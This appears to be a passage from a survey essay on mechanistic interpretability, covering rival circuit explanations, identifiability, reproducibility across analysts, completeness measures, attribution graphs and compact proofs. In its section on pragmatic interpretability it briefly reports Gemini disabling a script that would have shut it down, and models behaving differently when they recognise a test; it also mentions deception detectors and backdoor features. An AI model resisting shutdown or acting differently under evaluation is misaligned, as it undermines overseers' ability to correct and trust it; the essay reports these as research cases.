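Training rewards a natural language autoencoder for any description that lets the reconstructor recover the activation, even when some of the details don't affect the output. A predictive concept decoder is rewarded only if its concepts help predict behaviour, so its training is closer to a test of predictive validity. Its short list of concepts also lets people see which ones an answer was based on.

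But people still have to name the concepts, and the training doesn't reward accurate names. The encoder and decoder could use a concept that people have labelled "legal documents" to also carry information about something else, like the "banana" code. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests making explanation utility part of the training objective by adding a reward for how well people do with the assistant's answers, with a language model standing in for the people. This reward could also favour answers that lead readers to correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

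### When a wrong mechanism predicts well

Suppose the bank's network counts an applicant's credit cards, but the engineer thinks it adds up their debts. Most people with many cards also owe a lot, so the engineer might forecast 95% of decisions correctly. Testing another thousand applications of the same kind would only make the engineer more confident. The forecasts would fail once people began combining their card debts into a single loan, because they would then have large debts but few cards. To discover the mistake earlier, the engineer would need to test applicants with one card and a large debt, and would have reason to do so only after thinking that the network might be counting cards.

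The asthma rule in the pneumonia models had the same weakness, since it forecast well only while hospitals kept to their usual practice. Nor could any number of correct sums show whether a network uses Clock or Pizza. (Keyon Vafa and colleagues' study of a model that predicts orbits raises a similar problem in physics.)

Changing the inputs doesn't always distinguish between the alternatives either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the effects of a steering vector with those of a different vector, made by adding a perpendicular component to the first. The outputs were mostly similar, even on new topics and in new genres, though the differences were larger for truthfulness and agreeableness. Someone could correctly predict what the first vector does on all these prompts and still be wrong that it is the direction the model uses.

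Forecasts therefore need to be combined with the interventions described earlier. The engineer could take two applicants with the same debt but different numbers of cards, and patch the activations that represent the number of cards from one into the other. If the decision changes, the network isn't just adding up debts, even if that explanation has predicted the decision correctly for 95% of applicants.

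## Checking whether another analyst would reach the same explanation

The bank's auditor gives a second analyst the same network and tools that the engineer used. The analyst finds a different circuit that passes every test the engineer's circuit passed. The bank now has two explanations, and the fact that the engineer's came first is not a reason to prefer it.

### When two explanations conflict

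A set of tests has identifiability if only one explanation can pass them. The term comes from statistics. For example, if y = (a + b)x, measurements of x and y can show that a + b is 5, but no amount of data can determine a and b separately.

Two explanations can differ without conflicting. Mislabelled training records and a direction in layer 7 could both explain the same refusal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of it. "It adds up debts" and "it counts credit cards" conflict in this sense.

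### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests for identifiability in networks so small that researchers can check nearly every candidate explanation. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are many ways to build XOR out of simpler operations, including

(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)
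(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁),

so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses and where.

The researchers first searched for circuits by testing every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections with the rest deleted. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, requiring every neuron's gate to be consistent with the gates feeding into it. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

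One neuron can have several readings. If its activation is x₁ + x₂, where each input is 0 or 1, it takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. The neuron computes OR if we treat anything above 0.5 as "true", but AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. The activations give us no reason to prefer either threshold, and we can face more choices like this when we interpret neurons in the next layer.

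The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms they counted for networks of this depth. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each of the two.

They then trained many more networks on various logic gates. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to about 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. The larger figures are underestimates, because the researchers had to skip the biggest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit.

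The counts fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many things with the same parts. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Matching the output of XOR is an easy test with only four cases, so the 85 circuits are not very surprising. The 159 mappings are more worrying because they got a perfect score on a causal test.

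### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a rival to one they already have. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 by penalising the search for reusing connections from the first circuit. They obtained circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each scored the right name above the wrong one every time, even with all other connections set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways of doing the task, not *the* mechanism.

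However, removing either circuit from the full model reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained. So neither circuit simply acts as a backup for the other. Both may depend on the few connections they share, or the rest of the network may interfere. A search that can choose any thousand connections might also pick out a set that works in isolation but that the model doesn't ordinarily use, like a dormant path.

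Rival explanations can also exist within a single small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions that take two steps, such as one where a model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can answer "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character made the model prefer "Simba". This worked in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer without the other. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

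### One task and 15,840 analyses

Besides knowing that rival explanations exist, we need to know how often two competent analysts would disagree. Mahale (2026) measured this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale preregistered a plan to run every combination of settings for seven choices, including the search method, the replacement activations, the measure of a circuit's performance and the threshold for accepting a circuit. Every setting came from a published implementation. One search method crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

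A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the sort that a company might file under the EU AI Act. The claim gave the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. If ten analyses split 6, 3 and 1 between three claims, there are 45 pairs of analyses. Fifteen pairs agree on the most common claim and three agree on the next, so 27 pairs disagree and F is 27/45, or 0.6. The formula gives the same answer: 1 − (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0)/(10×9) = 0.6.

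In Mahale's study, 73.2% of pairs of analyses disagreed. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a company should be allowed to file a claim at tolerance α only if at least 1 − α of the analyses support it. At a tolerance of 20%, a claim needs 80% support, so the most common claim, with 41.1%, could not be filed.

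The disagreement shrinks a lot when the analyses have more in common:

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All analyses, full claim | 73.2% |
| Same performance measure, full claim | 59.4% |
| All analyses, claim about layers only | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size, claim about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, claim about layers only | 38.2% |

Size matters so much because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A network's ten most important connections could easily be in late layers while most of its top ten thousand are in early ones. Two analysts who reported these circuits would have simplified the network to different degrees, so their claims would not strictly conflict. The 27.1% is therefore a better estimate of real conflict than the 73.2%, but it averages over very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led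 to the same claim, while at each smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed about the full claim.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on a second model but had not yet run it. The threshold also kept 3,947 of the 3,960 analyses that used one performance measure but only 877 of the 3,960 that used another, so more than half of the claims depend on a single measure.

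### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits made of different connections might still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models and a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict "D". In each model, they searched for a circuit three times with words from each of four frequency bands and three times with a mixture, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their connections on average, and circuits from the same band shared 39%.

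Connections found only with rarer words should help much less with common ones if they are specialised for rarer words. To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared under all five conditions and added those found under only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the kind of words used to find them and by 73.3 points on the other kinds. Across the five models, the gain on other kinds of words was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original kind. Swapping activations between prompts with rarer and more common words also worked about as well as swapping them between prompts of the same kind. The researchers conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

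They also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In these models, the connections found for only one rule didn't help with the other.

Mahale also tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable, by comparing their answers sentence by sentence. Two circuits were both right or both wrong 60% of the time, about what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

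The studies probably disagree because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the same search method, with one threshold per model. Every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. Mahale varied the method, and a third of his circuits had only ten connections. Circuits that small picked the right name about half the time, which is no better than guessing, so they can hardly be doing the task in the same way. Makou and colleagues had avoided the family of fast search methods that Mahale used. When they tried one of those methods at matching circuit sizes, its circuits recovered at most about 15% of the accuracy, except in the smallest model.

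The sentence-by-sentence comparisons are weak evidence about whether the circuits share a mechanism. Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. But the circuits were 88% to 96% accurate on average, and at those accuracies two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on 79% to 92% of examples (0.88² + 0.12² is 0.79). So this agreement isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. A kappa near zero isn't evidence of different mechanisms either, because it shows only that the circuits fail on different examples. The tests that added connections and swapped activations are much better evidence. They suggest that circuits that do this task well are interchangeable, but analysts who choose their methods freely may not find one.

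### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some disagreement would disappear with better measurements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) distinguish non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data, from instability, which may come from small samples or rough approximations. They measured instability and don't claim that it proves non-identifiability.

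When the effect of a single connection in GPT-2 was calculated exactly for each input, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. An analyst who averages over a small dataset could therefore easily rank the connections in the wrong order.

They then repeated whole searches on three tasks and three models. For each, they made 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their connections. They shared about 80% when the data was newly generated or the prompts were paraphrased. Sampling with replacement may be a harsher test because it leaves out around a third of the examples each time.

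Changing the settings could matter more than changing the data. On a task that requires choosing a later year, one setting gave a circuit for a Llama model that shared only 9% of its connections with the most typical circuit. But these circuits had only 10 to 33 connections. On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time. As in Mahale's study, some of the variation is between circuits that don't work.

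Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets share 80% of their connections on average. By that standard, most of the circuits in their study were unstable.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not mind having several explanations. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that a good theory has to be right about what we can observe, and that we can accept it without believing the rest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this view to sparse autoencoders. We can use their features for prediction and control without claiming that these features are the model's real concepts.

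This attitude works well for prediction but less well for control, because explanations that predict equally well can lead to different repairs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny system that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output for every input. But an engineer who accepts {A} as the explanation and wants to stop the system from outputting 1 will delete A and find that the outputs are the same as before.

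Some explanations that appear to be rivals may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) disputes the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, since biologists describe mechanisms at several levels and don't treat the lowest as the most real. The neuron whose activation is x₁ + x₂ is an example. It counts how many inputs are 1, and "OR" and "AND" are both coarser descriptions of that count. This reasoning doesn't apply to "early layers" and "late layers" as claims about circuits of the same size, or to the bank's choice between debts and credit cards.

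Stricter tests, such as intervening on one part at a time, can rule out some rivals. When X is 0 and we set B to 1, the system outputs 1, but {A} predicts 0. Setting A to 1 instead rules out {B} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* similarly suggests requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help with A and B, because {A} and {B} are equally small, and it would exclude {A, B}, the only complete description.

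These interventions work because they create a state that no input produces, in which A and B differ. This is also a drawback, because if an explanation has to be right about every artificial state, a good account of the model's ordinary behaviour could fail because of a dormant path. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow any mapping, many rival explanations would remain even after a perfect score on every interchange intervention.

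Researchers can also run many analyses and report what the results have in common. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes a method that repeats a search under many settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. This approach suits the copying task. In all but the smallest Pythia model, the connections that Makou and colleagues found under at least three of their five conditions were nearly as accurate as the full circuits. The approach would fail on A and B, though, because if half the analyses found {A} and half found {B}, no part would appear in most of them and the core would be empty. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues collected 20 circuits for the indirect-object task, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

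### Underdetermination in physics

Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the evidence can't decide between it and an incompatible rival. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* cites two formulations of classical mechanics as an example. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, they start from

Lagrangian: L = ½mv² − ½kx²
Hamiltonian: H = p²/2m + ½kx²,

where x is the weight's position, v its velocity and p its momentum. The Lagrangian formulation considers whole paths through time and selects one for which small changes to the path leave the total of L unchanged. The Hamiltonian formulation gives the rate at which position and momentum change at each moment. Both imply that mass times acceleration equals −kx, so they predict the same motion. If physicists can live with this, perhaps interpretability researchers can too.

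You can derive either formulation of mechanics from the other, so no experiment will ever separate them, and an engineer can safely use whichever is easier. But rival circuits have usually agreed only on the tests run so far. Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, so they can often find an experiment that separates the circuits, just as a closer look at the logits separated Clock from Pizza. They should treat the choice between two circuits as a matter of convenience only after they have looked for such an experiment and have good reason to think there isn't one.

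### Rules for reporting

Lan and colleagues want interpretability studies to be auditable, but they don't propose a fixed set of rules. They call for a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines that remain open to revision. They do give examples of what the guidelines might contain. Their procedure for auditing a study that uses activation patching has ten steps, which come down to these:

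1. Define the behaviour and the hypothesis.
2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and measures.
3. Check that the prompts are relevant, and that the altered prompts look natural and really change the model's behaviour.
4. Check that the measure and the patched parts match the claim.
5. Run the model without patching, then reproduce some of the reported results.
6. Repeat the analysis with other measures, alterations, seeds and prompts.
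7. Look for parts that duplicate or oppose each other, and record the study's limitations.

Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study passes the checks on its data, prompts and code, but it scored each part of the model only by its effect on the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important parts have no effect or the opposite effect. Lan and colleagues would not let clinicians rely on the study until someone repeated it with a better measure. They add that passing an audit justifies more confidence in a study, but the study could still be wrong.

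Repeating an analysis with other settings would have revealed much of the disagreement that Mahale found. Lan and colleagues don't specify how much disagreement is too much, but Mahale's filing rule does. The rule requires a company to list the settings a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into claims. The company must then report the flip rate, the share of analyses that produced the most common claim, and how many analyses it discarded under each setting. A regulator could apply the rule without deciding which settings are correct.

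The rule's weakness is that its result depends on which analyses are listed. In the example with ten analyses, the most common claim had 60% support. If the company added ten slight variations of a setting that led to this claim, support for the claim would rise to 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the company could file it.

Analysts can also agree and be wrong. If they all used guided backpropagation on the same picture, they would get the same saliency map, but a network with random weights might produce nearly the same map.

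## Deciding how much of the network has to be explained

The circuit for completing sentences with "Mary" describes what 26 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads do on one kind of sentence. Even if every analyst agreed on it, we wouldn't know what those heads do on other text, or what most of the model does. Similarly, the bank's engineer can explain refusals for large debts without knowing how the model makes its other decisions.

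Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to explain. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand networks fully from the bottom up, and pragmatic interpretability, which focuses on safety problems where researchers can measure their progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI has argued for seeking a full understanding, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has argued for accepting a partial one.

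### The case for a full explanation

Gao compares interpretability to debugging a computer program. A programmer can add print statements to report individual variables, but each gives only a little information. A debugger, which pauses the program and shows what it is doing, often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether a model is helpful or only pretending to be.

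Gao also argues that understanding will remain useful after today's models are replaced. Future systems may be very different from current ones. Developers who understand why a safety method works, rather than having only found it by trial and error, have a better chance of knowing whether it will work on a new system, and may get some warning before it fails.

Gao has no precise definition of full understanding but thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it, for example with causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker measures and make them stricter over time.

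One critic replied that no person could fully understand a large model, because the world is very detailed and models absorb much of that detail. Perhaps a person only needs to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, but to be certain of an answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. In GPT-2, for example, someone who had studied only the name mover heads would have expected their removal to do far more damage than it did, because backup heads compensated for the loss. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such arrangements as OR gates, which typically link several backup paths. The critic also asked what would make the approach ambitious if we settled for answers that are probably right.

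This is a good argument against aiming for certainty, but Gao's debugger doesn't require it. Programmers use debuggers on programs too long for anyone to remember. The critic also supports most of the projects Gao has in mind, partly because their results seem more likely to apply to future systems.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) draw their main evidence from networks designed to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

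The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code about equally well. When the researchers ablated a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

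One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. It has 12 nodes (neurons, or single channels through which a layer reads or writes) and 9 connections. An early layer detects quotation marks and records each one's type. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. If k of the n tokens are open brackets, the average is roughly proportional to k/n, so a long nested list could fool the model. For a nested list with 2 open brackets among 40 tokens, k/n is 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with 1 among 10. The model did make mistakes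 on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets.

These forecasts are better evidence than the circuits' size, because they concern inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuits. But the researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to build or fully explain the most capable models this way.

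They hope instead that large models reuse patterns found in small ones, or that a sparse model could imitate a dense one on a narrow range of important inputs, such as those involving deception. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark was used and mapped this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

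### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on simple stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that shouldn't exist, using a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. That is more than the 10 or so nodes needed for the real task of choosing "he" or "she", but still very few.

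Drori also used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. If both people are women, the second method gives "him", which is wrong. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it couldn't have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that almost always failed on these sentences.

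Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. Given enough parts to choose from, a search can find a combination that does the task after everything else has been removed. Drori set the removed parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages but may have made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their averages isn't a perfect test either, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. A small circuit may be easy to understand because the search has left out the complicated things the network does.

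### The case for a partial explanation

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these features, but their errors show no sign of disappearing and contain real concepts as well as noise. Interventions are hard to interpret because backup parts can compensate for them. Models also now rely on long reasoning and outside tools, so their behaviour depends on much more than a single calculation. Networks designed to be interpretable remain too expensive.

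The team suspects that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also improve performance. Interpretability has mostly succeeded in explaining the clear structure, and the team is willing to leave the rest unexplained.

Nanda's team recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, then a proxy task that measures progress towards it. For example, the goal might be to stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, and the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Anthropic partly succeeded at this with a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, despite having only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods. When Gemini disabled a script that would have shut it down before it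 finished some maths problems, the researchers read its written reasoning, without having to look at its activations, and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, Gemini always complied.

A proxy task can also be misleading. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such cases but miss more careful deception. The team advises continuing to look for ways a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal.

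This approach faces the same objection as actionability, that asking for uses too early will hold back basic science. One critic asks what Newton and Darwin would have done if they had needed results within ten years. Nanda's team accepts that this may be right and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity. But it thinks too many already do, and recommends checking after about two weeks whether an idea has produced any progress.

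Another critic worries that metrics will gradually replace understanding. Methods that use a model's internals take a lot of resources, and if they have to beat prompting on every task, researchers will keep only those that improve a score, whether or not they teach us anything about the network. Nanda's team has a partial answer, because proxy tasks can test understanding directly, for example by having researchers find a planted objective or predict the result of an intervention. This helps when researchers choose the task with an explanation in mind, but not much if they drop an accurate explanation because a prompt changes the behaviour more effectively.

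### Working from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the bottom-up approach more firmly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which many weak interactions produce behaviour that nobody can understand by studying one part at a time. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

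Size is another reason to doubt that a short explanation can cover a whole model. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could explain the model, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same things. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model. They point out that models often behave much as before when someone removes an entire layer, which suggests that the network's overall organisation matters more than any one part.

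Potts replies that networks should be easier to understand than living things, since people designed them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists haven't given up, so AI researchers shouldn't either. What biologists know about a cell fills many books and is still useful, which also suggests an answer to the argument from size. However, Jonas and Kording learned little from applying standard methods to the processor they studied, which was also a closed system that people had built.

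The argument about unusual cases also counts against representation engineering. A direction for honesty is a very short summary of a very large model, so it will leave out exceptions too. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because temperature and pressure follow fairly reliable laws of their own. Researchers would need similarly reliable laws for directions in a network, and the uneven results of steering suggest they haven't found them yet.

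### How to measure completeness

In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a sceptic complained that existing work failed to explain much of models' performance. A common way to put a number on this is

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_explained) / (L_removed − L_model).

L_model is the network's normal loss. L_removed is the loss when researchers set some of its activations to zero, and L_explained is the loss when they replace those activations with the values the explanation gives.

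A high score can be misleading because the baseline, setting activations to zero, does so much damage. In 2024, Gao and other OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features. The reconstructions recovered about 98% of the loss relative to that baseline, but the model was only about as good as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Late in training, small improvements in loss take a lot of compute and may reflect many abilities, so the missing 2% could include much of what makes the model interesting.

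Another measure is the share of the variance in the activations that an explanation doesn't account for. This measure counts differences in activations regardless of how much they affect the output. It also gives little weight to rare events, so leaving out a feature that is active on one token in a million hardly changes the score, even if that feature triggers a backdoor.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead counted how many weights they could explain. For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program f to predict the positions in a text where the weight matters. They scored it by

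recovery = 1 − (L_f − L_model) / (L_removed − L_model),

where L_f is the loss when the weight works only at the positions f picks out. Suppose the loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where f applies brings it down to 2.002, recovery is 0.8. They also restored the weight everywhere else, which should recover almost nothing. To count, a description had to recover at least 75% of the effect while its opposite recovered at most 25%, and it could apply to no more than half of all positions. Without this limit, "the weight always matters" could pass.

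| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages come from only a sample of non-zero weights in the perceptrons. They support the claim that sparse training makes networks easier to understand, but even in the best case, about 85% of these weights have no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Individual weights may be the wrong units for a dense network, so the 0.4% doesn't mean people can understand only 0.4% of Pythia.

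### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's method for explaining its own models gives up some rigour to work on much larger networks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features contributed to one output.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a few features at a time from a long list, but it learns to reproduce what the perceptrons compute.
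2. Substitute its features for the perceptrons to make a replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, freeze the attention patterns at their original values and add error terms that make up for whatever the features get wrong.
4. Draw an arrow from each feature s to each later feature t that it affects, with strength a_s × w_st, where a_s is the first feature's activation and w_st is the weight between them.
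5. Remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output.

The last step typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Even then, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people group similar features and name the groups.

For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the graph shows the model first recalling Texas and then Austin. According to *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and naming, researchers have found very similar steps in Claude Haiku and in Llama 3.1 8B. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose another symptom to ask about for a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and nausea. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt didn't mention. When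 researchers suppressed these features, the model's first choice became "decreased appetite", which fits its second diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system.

After the third step, the adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this however bad the features are, so the match doesn't show that the explanation is complete. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text might be different. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it.

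Jack Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes. A quarter is impressive for a model that size, but the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying. The figure is also a share of prompts, not of the model, and each graph may omit much of what the model does on its prompt.

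### Compact proofs

Loss recovered is an average, so a high value doesn't rule out an explanation failing badly on some input. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed testing explanations by using them to prove how well a network performs. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless.

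An explanation can make a useful proof shorter. These networks work by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. A smaller number can cause a mistake only by drawing attention away or by adding to the wrong answer's score. A proof can therefore cover many inputs at once by using the worst harm each smaller number could do. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the guaranteed accuracy will be low.

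Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and explanations that were more faithful to the network gave stronger guarantees. A compact proof therefore tests an explanation's brevity and completeness together. Because a proof has to cover every input, people can't make a bad explanation look good by choosing a favorable average.

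### Networks that combine permutations

The contradictory accounts of networks that learned to combine permutations show why this is useful. A permutation is a reordering of items, such as a shuffle of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. Each network receives two shuffles, a and b, and has to output the combined shuffle ab.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks represent each shuffle a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

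trace[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹],

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab, because the matrices then cancel out. This generalises the Clock algorithm. For addition on a clock face, ρ(a) can be a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace is then 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice Clock's score.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and found a different algorithm. On their account, the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets. One coset contains the 24 shuffles that move the fifth card to first place. If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to third place, and the second moves the third card to first, the combined shuffle moves the fifth card to first place and so belongs to that coset. The network can find the answer by combining many facts like this.

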